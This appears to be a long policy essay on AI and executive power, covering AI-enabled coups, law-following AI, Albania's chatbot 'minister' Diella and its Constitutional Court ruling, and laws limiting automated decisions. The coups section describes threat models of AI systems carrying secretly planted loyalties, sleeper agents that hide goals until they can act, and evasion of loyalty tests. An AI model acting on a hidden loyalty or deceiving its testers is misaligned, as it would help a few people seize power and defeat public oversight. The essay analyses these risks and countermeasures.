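Rozenshtein says that none of his five mechanisms needs AGI, which in October 2025 he thought might be decades away. He argues that today's tools are enough, or will be within a few years.

He is right about using AI to watch the staff. In January 2025 the Trump administration offered federal employees deferred resignation, and its Department of Government Efficiency used Llama 2, a model Meta had released in 2023, to sort their replies. Meta could not have refused, because anyone can download the model. The department later asked employees to list their week's accomplishments and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. The same technology could search official emails for signs of disloyalty.

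Current AI can also enforce laws on a large scale, though not perfectly. Rozenshtein cites facial recognition that is more than 99.9 percent accurate. At exactly 99.9 percent, a system that checked 10 million people could misidentify 10,000 of them. A president who wanted to avoid wrongful arrests would need a better system or a lot of staff to check its work. Crude AI is enough for some abuses, though, because a president willing to accept wrongful arrests could start using it immediately.

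The claim is much weaker as a case for doing without officials. TrumpGPT could flag a draft rule that departs from the president's policy, but somebody would still have to rewrite the rule and defend it in court. Rozenshtein's immigration example, in which officers "blindly execute" millions of the algorithm's directives, assumes the obedience that AI is supposed to produce. Monitoring makes disobedience easier to punish, but a president who dismisses disobedient officials needs others who can do their jobs.

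AI could supply those replacements only if it were about as capable as the people it replaced. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, concede that AI has yet to transform the executive branch, but repeat that existing systems could bring about many of the trends described in the lecture. But the "swarm of loyal robotic bureaucrats" they describe a president commanding would be made up of future agents that match human experts at any task on a computer, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. Existing AI can therefore give a president more control over his officials, but he would need something like AGI to stop depending on them.

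### Officials who refuse, leak or resign

That dependence restrains the chief executive. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, point out that an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them might refuse. They may refuse out of conscience or because they fear prosecution under a later president. Even officials who are unwilling to resist openly can resign, which deprives the leader of their expertise and alerts everyone else.

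Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) recounts how the leaders of the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service declined to use President Nixon's "enemies list" to select people for audits. Nixon could have dismissed the Treasury secretary and the tax commissioner at any time, but both believed they had their own duty to execute the law faithfully, and their agency had a strong tradition of independence. This case suggests that officials can restrain a president even when the law doesn't protect them from dismissal.

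Others restrain leaders by exposing them. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter list the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the Snowden leaks among the scandals that became public because employees or officers spoke up. Agencies would design their AI systems to keep government secrets, so by default those systems would not disclose such scandals.

The fewer people an illegal plan needs, the less likely it is that someone will refuse to take part or leak it. Suppose a plan needs 50 officials, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing or leaking it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If AI agents do most of the work and the plan needs only three people, the chance rises to about 86 percent. Real officials do not decide independently, because leaders choose loyal people for such work and colleagues influence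 one another. Many people may therefore take part, as soldiers did in the My Lai massacre, which other soldiers later exposed.

A large bureaucracy is also an expensive and unreliable way to restrain a leader. Civil servants who can delay an illegal order can delay a lawful one they dislike, and they may misinterpret a lawful order or never hear about it. An agency that resists abuse may be hard to reform for the same reasons. Its information stays in separate offices, its procedures accumulate, and a new minister who wants to simplify them needs the cooperation of the people who run them. Citizens then wait months for decisions and may conclude that voting changes nothing, which can make a strong leader more attractive. Rozenshtein accepts much of this and thinks government should use AI to deliver faster, less biased service, but he also suggests that bureaucratic friction may be "a feature,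 not a bug".

Whether he is right depends on which friction AI removes. A government gains little when a permit sits in the wrong office for six weeks, but it could lose a great deal if no official could refuse to audit the president's enemies. Both the delays and the refusals occur because officials who think for themselves are harder to direct. It would be better to remove only the delays, and law-following AI is an attempt to do that.

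### Coups that need few people

The more serious danger is that a leader might need so few people that their refusals would no longer matter. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines how one person or a small group could seize control of a state, including an established democracy, and identifies three risk factors.

- **Loyalty to one person.** A leader replaces officials or soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. This could happen without an openly illegal design. An army in a hurry might train robots to follow both the law and the head of state and never specify which takes priority.
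- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has the company's AI workers build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of systems. Those systems pass it on to their successors until an army buys some of them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few company executives or officials keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons far better than anyone who might stop them.

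These risks can reinforce one another. An executive whose AI workforce is openly loyal to him, for instance, could use it to plant secret loyalties that no outsider has the technology to detect. The plotters would not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

Forethought says that all three factors require AI far more advanced than today's, which supports the distinction between helping a president control people and replacing them. Forethought offers mainly plausible scenarios as evidence. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought concedes that such deception is still basic and easy to discover. It also gives little support for its claim that countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels.

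The countermeasures are sensible. They include audits for hidden loyalties, several independent suppliers of military AI, and a rule that no one person may direct enough military systems to stage a coup. A leader who was gaining power would try to remove them, so Forethought wants governments to adopt them before anyone sees a clear opportunity to seize control.

Even a successful plotter might not keep power. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who seizes power through AI also makes it easier for a misaligned system to take over, because the plotter has to trust the AI with the coup and cannot easily bring in other people to supervise it.

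### When the project becomes the government

Forethought takes the possibility of concentrated power further in *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note it describes as closer to work in progress. The first organisation to build AGI might become a world government without setting out to. The argument runs as follows:

1. If developers can align AGI at all, someone must decide whose instructions or principles it follows. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the last word, and with it control over the systems that the AGI goes on to build.
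2. If AGI can then improve AI very quickly, the project may soon have a superintelligence and an enormous lead. It might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and prevent rivals from catching up.
3. At that point the project decides what happens to the rest of the world. It could give power back, but nobody could make it do so.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Forethought says that nobody knows how fast such an "intelligence explosion" would be, how long it would last, or whether one project could sustain it without outside help. Other countries might threaten war or withhold parts for making chips. A private company is less likely than a state to get this far, because its own government can watch it and take it over.

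Forethought still thinks the scenario strengthens the case for a government-led project, since companies have no experience of governing political power and the government would probably intervene anyway. It prefers a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement. Each country's share of the vote would be fixed, because if votes followed population, a country might gain control by rapidly creating digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty.

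This advice conflicts with the earlier work on coups, which recommends avoiding a single centralised project unless one is necessary to reduce other risks. A government can oversee a company building AGI, but a coalition of governments has no higher authority over it and relies on its members to watch one another. Forethought says the advice considers only this scenario and leaves out many other factors.

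Its case for excluding most of the world is weaker. It measures moral diversity in powers of ten, so going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight, while including all 8 billion people adds only about one or two more. The billions of people without a vote would have good reason to use a different scale, because this one makes leaving them out look like a small loss.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

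All of these dangers are worse if AI does whatever its owner wants. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and their co-authors call such systems "AI henchmen". A henchman obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. They want the law to require AI agents, especially those in government, to be loyal only within legal limits and to refuse illegal orders.

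O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a president in 2032 who is losing an election and secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. A law-following agent would refuse, and it would also have to respect core constitutional rights and basic tort law, the rules on compensating people for harm. They do not require an agent to obey every minor rule perfectly, and they accept that it may sometimes have to risk being wrong about the law.

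In their other main example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a prisoner, who permanently loses some of his sight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will usually pay. If the warden were an AI, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person, the staff it deceived are not liable, and the state may have immunity. They propose making AI agents "legal actors", with legal duties but not necessarily rights. They also suggest that Congress could let people sue the federal government for harm done by its AI henchmen. That would close much of the accountability gap even if the technical problem remained unsolved, but compensation would come too late to prevent a coup.

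They therefore want agencies to test agents before deployment. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, likewise want governments to verify that an agent obeys the law before entrusting it with power. Other possible safeguards include chips that run only certified agents and a rule allowing courts to annul directives issued by AI henchmen. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a complete ban on government AI, though simpler, would be wise, because citizens would miss out on better services, foreign rivals might not ban it too, and officials may need trusted AI to supervise the AI that companies build.

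In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) critically examines the proposal, asking what existing law offers as a model for an actor without legal personality and whether aligning AI with the law is technically feasible. Feasibility is the greater difficulty. A secretly loyal system could behave lawfully throughout its tests, so the tests would be least reliable for the agents it is most important to catch. Plotters could also divide an illegal plan into tasks that each look harmless. Even without a plot, everyone on an enemies list might have a questionable tax return, and an agent that saw one return at a time could find each audit lawful without seeing that the targets came from the list.

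### Who tells the agents what the law is

An agent that refuses illegal orders needs a way to decide what is illegal. If it relies on its own legal reasoning, it might reach conclusions that few lawyers would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer that the agent predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences such as bribery, which don't make an order legal. This method also gives little guidance on the many rules for the executive branch that are unlikely ever to reach a court.

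The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the attorney general and the Office of Legal Counsel. If AI agents had to accept these interpretations, a president could have his lawyers approve an illegal order before he gave it. If agents could reject them, software would sometimes override an elected president's interpretation of the law, and a statute requiring this might intrude on his constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether agents should have to accept the president's interpretations. This is the hardest question for their proposal, because any answer gives somebody control over what every agent will refuse to do.

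Giving that control to the courts has a similar drawback. If one district judge could change the interpretation that all government AI agents followed, one person's eccentric view would take effect everywhere at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country hear such disputes first.

Panels would not remove the uniformity that Vredenburgh warned of. Suppose that 30 percent of competent lawyers would consider an order illegal. In an office of 20 lawyers, about six would probably object, and the president would have to persuade or replace them. If the office used 20 copies of one model that followed the majority view, all of them would comply. They might all refuse another order, which could stop a lawful programme overnight. Using models from several developers would help, unless they all learned the same reading of the law.

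More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that testing could slow the adoption of useful AI in government. They believe careful design can limit the delay but have not yet produced that design.

### What Congress and the courts could do

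Rozenshtein's remedies include law-following AI, although he says researchers still need to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. He would also require Congress to approve the most capable systems before the executive branch deploys them, and have emergencies end after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews them. An independent inspector general with technical staff and access to secrets could examine government AI. Congress could rebuild its expertise by restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, its former advisory body on technology.

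He admits he is more confident about the problem than about these remedies. A president can veto limits on his own power, interpret them narrowly or classify the systems they cover. Inspectors may become too close to the agencies they inspect, and human approval may become a formality. His most ambitious remedy is for judges and scholars to reconsider the unitary executive theory, so that parts of the government remain free to disagree with the president.

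That would help while people run those parts. But if an independent commissioner replaced her staff with obedient AI agents, she would have the same unchecked command over her agency that Rozenshtein fears in a president. Protecting her from dismissal would divide power among more leaders, but it would not restore the officials below them who could refuse orders.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether engineers could build some of the lost checks into the systems, so that government AI automatically obeyed court orders or reported abuses to Congress. Automatic reports could replace some of the leaks that now depend on one employee's courage. A president could not intimidate the system, though he might get someone to alter it. Congress would still have to act on the reports, but its members often put party before institution, and many would want the president to succeed.

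## Albania's AI minister and the Constitutional Court

Albania has given an AI system a real ministerial title. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as a member of his cabinet. A year later the country's Constitutional Court ruled on a challenge to the decrees behind the move. Diella is much weaker than the systems in the previous sections and nowhere near AGI, so its performance would reveal little about how well an AGI could govern. The case is about whether a state can make software a minister, who answers for what the software does, and who can go to court about it.

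### From virtual assistant to "minister"

The government launched Diella, named after the Albanian word for sun, on 19 January 2025 as the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the national portal for public services. AP (2025) reported that Microsoft had helped with the project. By September the assistant had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents from the portal carried its digital seal, according to government figures in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Software can seal a certificate without exercising discretion, so up to this point Diella was an ordinary example of algorithmic governance.

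On 11 September Rama announced Diella's promotion. Imeri (2025), in *Albania's Diella*, quotes him calling it the first cabinet member "not physically present but virtually created by Artificial Intelligence". Its portfolio was public tenders, the competitions through which a government awards contracts to private firms. Rama promised that tenders would be "100 percent free of corruption". Channels TV's *Experts Question Albania's AI-Generated Minister* reports the promise alongside experts' technical, political and ethical doubts. Corruption in government contracts is a major obstacle to Albania's entry into the European Union, so Rama had reason to want foreign governments to hear the promise too.

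Rama had introduced Diella as a colleague of the other ministers, but the decrees appointing his government treated it as one of his own tasks. President Bajram Begaj's decree no. 331 of 12 September appointed Rama prime minister and made him responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Decree no. 333 of 15 September, which appointed the Council of Ministers, Albania's cabinet, repeated this. Imeri stressed that Diella was a virtual minister and not a minister for AI, but the government's website called it Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

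Diella addressed parliament by video a week after the announcement. An avatar in traditional Albanian costume told the deputies that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them", according to Channels TV's *‘I’m Not Here To Replace People,’ Albania’s AI Minister Speaks To Parliament*. It also said it had been hurt when some people called it unconstitutional because it was not human. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave the avatar his own speaking time, on the ground that the decree had put Diella among his responsibilities, so procedurally the speech was the prime minister's. The deputies received a little information, which is the first part of accountability in Bovens's sense, but they could not exercise the second part, questioning, because the speech was a video.

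In December 2025 the heads of AKSHI, the state agency that had developed Diella, were placed under house arrest in a corruption investigation. In February 2026 the actor whose face the avatar uses sued the government. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* contrasts these investigations and lawsuits with the symbol of modernisation that Rama had presented only months before.

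BiEPAG's *Albania’s AI Minister dilemma* (2025) calls the appointment a staged spectacle and an extension of Rama's leadership style, which it describes as based on "authoritarian control and manipulation". The decrees give this criticism some support. If decisions about contracts really moved from the ministries to Diella, the prime minister alone would be responsible for the system making them. That would give him more control over who gets public money, although a defender could answer that sole responsibility is an advantage where ministries are corrupt, because voters would know whom to blame.

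### What a tender minister could decide

Rama's announcement suggested that Diella would have the authority to award contracts, but he later said that the government had not delegated final decisions to it. On his later account, Diella would only support the officials who made the decisions. The difference matters for the promise about corruption, because a corrupt official who keeps the final decision can ignore Diella's recommendations.

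Even full authority to pick winners would not have been enough to keep the promise. Suppose a town wants a new school roof. Firm A bids €100,000 and scores 70 out of 100 for quality. Firm B bids €120,000 and scores 90. The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price, and B gets 83.3 because A's price is 83.3 percent of B's. If price counts for 60 percent of the total and quality for 40 percent, A wins by 88 points to 86. If each counts for half, B wins by 86.7 to 85.

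A machine that followed its instructions exactly would produce either result, depending on the weights somebody had chosen. An official who wanted to help firm B could therefore choose weights that favoured it before the machine scored any bids. He could also write the specification so that only B qualified, or let B win with a low bid and approve a large price increase a year later. As with the savings test in the disability case, whoever sets the rules has the power. Software that only scores bids cannot be bribed, but it does not change who holds that power.

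An AGI could do more. It might compare a draft specification with thousands of earlier ones and find that only one firm fits the draft, or work out that two supposed rivals had written their bids together. As an adviser, it could report these findings to an auditor. To stop such practices by itself, it would need the power to rewrite specifications and refuse later price increases. It would then decide what the town buys and whether a builder's extra costs are reasonable, which takes much more discretion than adding up scores.

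The accounts of Diella cited here do not name any tender it evaluated or contract it awarded, so they give no basis for judging whether tenders have become cleaner. The 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents date from before its appointment, when it was an assistant. Its mission statement on the government's website, reproduced by JavaNews, mentions more accessible services, the digitalisation of state documents and the use of AI in important sectors, but not procurement. The Constitutional Court does describe Diella as a tool for processing procurement data faster, with the aim of preventing illegal acts.

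The government could publish better evidence. Researchers who study procurement often treat a tender with only one bidder as a warning sign, so a fall in the share of such tenders after September 2025 would be encouraging, particularly if prices fell as well. But firms that fix contracts could respond by inviting friends to submit losing bids, which would improve the figures without reducing corruption. Nobody could verify the "100 percent" claim, because the statistics don't include corruption that goes undetected.

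### Whom do the police arrest?

A common objection to AI officials is that the police have nobody to arrest if one awards a corrupt contract. The headline of VoxNews' *DW* (2025), a reprint of an article from the German broadcaster, raises the broader worry of what happens to responsibility "when power has no human face".

The objection is weak in ordinary cases of bribery. If a builder pays a programmer to raise his firm's score, the police can arrest them both. The investigation of AKSHI's leaders shows that the people who run such a system are still subject to the law, although it does not establish that anyone tampered with Diella, and house arrest is not a conviction. The investigation also exposes a weakness in the promise of incorruptible tenders, because staff at the agency that the machine depends on could still take bribes.

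Cases in which nobody took a bribe are harder. A system that learned from past contracts might favour established firms and shut out newcomers, even though no one had asked it to. A more capable system, told to increase the number of bids, might help a single owner bid under several names. Crimes like fraud usually require intent, and the officials in these cases had none, so there might be nobody to arrest.

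That is also true of many bad contracts that people award. When an honest committee misjudges a builder, a court may annul the contract or the minister may resign, but nobody goes to prison. The question about the police leaves out these other consequences, which can still follow an AI official's decisions if some person or agency has to answer for them.

The objection is right that the system can make guilt harder to prove. When an official fixes a tender, investigators can read his messages and offer his accomplice a lighter sentence for testifying. If he says that the software chose the winner, they have to show that he knew the choice was wrong or had arranged it. A law could make him answerable for the software's decisions in every other respect, but a criminal court would still need proof of intent. If the software were an AGI, he might be unable to follow its reasoning, and his excuse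 would often be true.

Albania's decrees assign responsibility to a person, the prime minister. He cannot examine every tender, and voters are unlikely to remove him over one contract for a school roof. Holding him responsible might work for a scandal that affects the whole system, but a builder who thinks the software misread her bid needs somebody closer to the decision.

### Why the court dismissed the challenge

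The opposition Democratic Party challenged Diella's appointment in the Constitutional Court. Thirty-nine of its deputies, more than the fifth of parliament needed to bring a case, asked the court to annul the parts of the two decrees that mentioned Diella. According to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), they argued that the constitution does not let a president create a virtual ministry by decree, that only parliament can establish a body of ministerial rank, and that Diella lacked the qualities the constitution requires of a minister.

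These arguments were mostly about who may create a ministry. The deputies had no particular contract to complain about and did not need one to make their case, so the court never had to consider a decision that Diella had made, or that an official had made by following Diella.

The court sent the case to a plenary session in November 2025, considered it on the documents on 26 May 2026, and dismissed it by a majority on 8 October. It examined three of its powers under Article 131 of the constitution and found that none covered the request, according to the announcement reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

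| What the court may review | Why this case did not qualify |
|---|---|
| Whether general rules made by public bodies are constitutional | The decrees addressed one person, the prime minister, and set no general rules |
| Disputes between branches of the state over their powers | The deputies had not shown that anyone had taken a power belonging to them |
| Whether constitutional officials are eligible for their posts | Diella is not such an official |

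The deputies had argued that a chatbot could not be a minister. In their third reason, the judges agreed that Diella was not one, and concluded that there was no minister whose eligibility they could review. If Begaj had appointed an unqualified human, the court could have examined the appointment, but the rules on ministers' qualifications did not apply to a chatbot at all. Klan Kosova's *Kushtetuesja nuk e njeh ministren “Diella”, por rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së* reports in its headline that the court does not recognise the minister but rejects the opposition's request.

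The court's second reason, that a dispute over powers must come from a body whose own powers are at stake, has a more practical drawback. The deputies complained that the president had interfered with the powers of the prime minister, the Council of Ministers and parliament, so they had no right to bring the dispute. Those institutions had little reason to bring it, because the prime minister wanted Diella, his ministers serve under him, and his party has a majority in parliament.

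Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the decrees remain in force, and the government can go on calling Diella a minister. But the court did not approve the appointment, because its full judgment, published on 9 November, held that there was no place for examining the deputies' claims on their merits, according to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026).

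### What the judges decided and what they said in passing

Common-law lawyers distinguish the reasons a court needs for its decision from its other remarks, which later courts may find persuasive but need not follow. The distinction is less formal in civil-law countries such as Albania, but it is still useful here because the court's decision did not depend on the sentences that matter most for government by AI.

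The findings about Diella's status helped decide the case, because the judges needed them to explain why they could not review Diella's eligibility. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the judges' description of the virtual minister as an AI program, not a natural person with legal capacity and the capacity to act independently. It therefore has no rights of its own. It is not a ministry either, because a ministry has an organisation, its own assets and legal responsibility for what it does.

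The court's reasons for finding that Diella was not a minister do not depend on how intelligent the software is. A company has legal personality because the law grants it, and a brilliant child cannot sign a contract that an adult of ordinary intelligence could. Unless the law changed, an AGI that ran every tender in Albania without help would still lack the legal capacity to act, and the same reasons would apply to it.

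The broader remarks concern any use of AI by the state. The judges wrote that public powers come from the constitution and statutes, and belong to the bodies or officials given them by those laws. Using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace these powers. Officials remain responsible for anything they do through AI and cannot use the technology as an excuse. Radio Nacional (2026) lists the further conditions the judges set. AI use needs a clear and foreseeable legal basis, especially where it may affect citizens' rights. Institutions must provide human oversight, cybersecurity and data protection, prevent discrimination, and be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

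The court could have dismissed the case without these remarks, but they are likely to matter because the court had never ruled on AI before and its announcement put the principle about public powers ahead of the three questions of jurisdiction. A firm that lost a contract could cite the principle in an ordinary court and argue that the award to a rival was invalid because no competent official had made it. That case would test the principle far better than the deputies' challenge did, because the judges would have to find out who had actually chosen the winner.

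That is also where the principle is weakest. When the judges say that a tool cannot transfer a power, they mean only that the transfer would have no legal effect. A procurement officer who signs whatever the system recommends still holds the power and the responsibility in law, as the court requires, so an AGI could come to govern in practice without breaking the court's rule. The requirement of human oversight might prevent this, but only if somebody specified what oversight involves, such as how long the officer must spend on each award or what she must be able to explain.

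The rule could also be hard on her, since she would have to answer for a system she might not be able to check. She could refuse to use it, but only if her superiors let her.

The principle doesn't settle whether parliament could pass a statute expressly giving an AI system the power to award contracts. Rama's government had only a decree that assigned him a task, but powers can come from statutes as well as from the constitution. The judges insisted that responsibility always rests with a public body or official, which suggests that they would resist such a statute, but the case did not involve one. Laws that reserve certain decisions for people address the question more directly.

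### Two dissents and a concurrence

Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented, arguing that the court should have examined the merits and annulled the provisions. In their view, an AI system cannot perform the constitutional function of a minister, which requires a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also argued that Diella's title conflicts with the laws on how the state administration and the Council of Ministers work, so it could not be treated as just a political choice or a matter of image.

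The majority could reply that a constitutional court should review legal acts and let voters judge the government's publicity. If the title gives Diella no powers, annulling it would change little. This is a reasonable view of a court's role, and it spares judges from ruling on titles that carry no powers.

But the dissenters are more convincing about the title. Citizens who believe that a minister has awarded a contract will reasonably expect that minister to answer for it, and may not look for the official who signed it. Officials may also find it harder to overrule a "minister" than software with a plainer name. Neither effect gives Diella any legal power, but both could shift power in practice, and the majority's reasoning provides no remedy. The dissent would have removed the title, though the same software could have kept doing the same work without it.

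A third judge agreed with the dismissal but thought the majority should have stopped at its first reason, that the provisions concerned an individual and set no general rules. Radio Nacional summarises this concurring opinion without naming its author. The judge objected that the deputies had not asked the court to settle a dispute over powers or to review anyone's eligibility. The principle *iura novit curia* ("the court knows the law") lets judges choose which legal rule applies to a request, but not change what the request is about. The judge also warned that the majority's approach could limit later access to the court, because a court will not normally hear a matter it has already decided.

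The majority had some reason to discuss eligibility, because the deputies did argue that Diella was unfit to be a minister. But they argued this in support of their request and did not ask the court to rule on it. The concurring judge's warning matters in practice because, if a later government claimed that a far more capable system really was a minister, someone might want to bring a proper case about eligibility and find that the court considered the question closed. On this judge's view, even the finding that Diella is not a constitutional official was unnecessary. Very little of what the court said about AI would then have been needed to decide the case.

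### An advisory seat in the United Arab Emirates

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet from January 2026 as an advisory member, a lesser title than minister. It would analyse decisions as ministers considered them and give technical advice. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. The announcement does not show whether the system took up the role on time or whether ministers have used it.

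As described, this is AI-assisted governance, so the objections that Albania's deputies raised would mostly not arise. The system could still have more influence than a "minister" that helps to process bids, because it would advise on policy in every field before the cabinet had decided. Whether it only advised in practice would depend on how often ministers departed from its recommendations and whether they could explain why. Outsiders would struggle to find that out, since cabinets usually deliberate in private.

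## Laws that reserve discretion for people

The Albanian judges never had to rule on a statute that gave software the power to decide, but other legal systems have rules on when a computer may make a public decision. Legislators wrote most of these rules for ordinary software, but the rules already exclude much of what an AGI government would do, because they require people to make the decisions that need judgement or could do serious harm.

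### Germany's bar on automated discretion

Since 1 January 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed agencies to issue fully automated administrative acts, as Ludwigs and Velling explain. An administrative act is a binding ruling on a particular case, such as a building permit. The section, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows full automation only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is discretion over what to do once the legal conditions are met, as when an authority "may" close a restaurant that breaks hygiene rules. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is leeway in judging whether the conditions are met, as when examiners grade an oral exam.

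Broadcasting fees meet both conditions. Households pay a flat sum, and Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets regional broadcasters fully automate fee notices, as long as the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment.

Section 35a has no exception for software that judges well, so the bar would apply even to an AGI that used discretion better than any official.

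The bar applies to fewer cases than it seems to, though. German courts normally decide for themselves what a vague statutory term means, and grant officials a margin of assessment only in special cases. So a phrase like "substantially limits" would not necessarily rule out full automation, even though two careful officials could apply it differently. Tax and social law also have their own provisions. Guckelberger (2024) explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that these allow full automation unless the case gives reason for an official to handle it, and that the agency has discretion over whether to automate. The warehouse worker's disability claim would probably fall under social law.

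An AGI would meet some of the safeguards more easily than the programs that legislators had in mind. A bill in the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg paired section 35a with a duty to consider important facts from a claimant that the automated process would otherwise miss. An AGI could read a letter about an unusual injury, which a simple program cannot do.

Section 35a also covers only acts that a machine issues entirely by itself. The section does not apply if an official approves the result, even if she looked at the file only briefly.

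New Zealand's government set a similar limit in May 2026, when parliament passed a bill extending automation in welfare. The government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) states that computers will make only straightforward decisions that "do not require discretion".

### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and safeguards the person's rights, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Automated decisions that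 use health data, as a disability claim would, need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The exception for decisions authorised by law matters most for governments, because agencies rarely make contracts with citizens over benefits, and someone who needs the money for rent cannot freely refuse consent. Under this exception, a parliament can allow automated decisions in a field by passing a statute with suitable safeguards, so Article 22 is a weaker barrier to government by AGI than its first sentence suggests.

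Article 22 of the GDPR is stronger than section 35a in one respect, because adding a human signature may not be enough to escape it. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Schufa, a German company that produces credit scores for banks, that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. If an official drew strongly on an AGI's assessment, the same reasoning could make the assessment itself the automated decision, even if she signed the final one.

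In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of situations in which they are allowed. Automated decisions authorised by law would still be allowed. The United Kingdom has gone further with its own version of the article. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate most significant decisions that do not use sensitive data, provided that people can find out about a decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

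### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government draws the line according to how much harm a decision could do. A department completes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and the result places the system at one of four levels. In the text that applied before June 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attached these requirements to them:

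| Level | Likely impact | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system | No special approval |
| III | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

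A person must therefore decide from level III upwards. At level I, a system could exercise considerable judgement on a minor permit, which section 35a would forbid. A purely mechanical calculation would need a human decision if it made somebody lose their home. This is a sensible way to ration officials' time. But the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, and the directive is a government policy that ministers can change without a vote in parliament.

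The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision, so departments cannot avoid it just by having an officer sign off. The directive also requires training that enables employees to review, explain and oversee the system. It might be impossible to train employees to do this with an AGI. If so, a strict reading of the directive would keep the AGI out of any work that requires such training, though a department under pressure to save money might treat attendance at the training as sufficient.

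At every level, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another person the deputy head names, is responsible for meeting the directive's requirements. The Government of Canada's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) required the substitute to be a senior official. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and more transparency among the aims.

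### The letter that was not a decision

The best-known Australian case involved a machine far simpler than an AGI. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. An official agreed he could pay the tax first while the office considered this request. The official then typed details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. The letter said the office would accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this sum as "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". Pintarich's bank lent him the money because of the letter, and he paid on time. The tax office later refused to waive most of the interest, saying it had never decided to do so.

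In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the natural reading of the tax office's letter was that it waived the interest Pintarich owed. He still lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision generally requires both a conclusion that someone reaches through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. Nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to waive it. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

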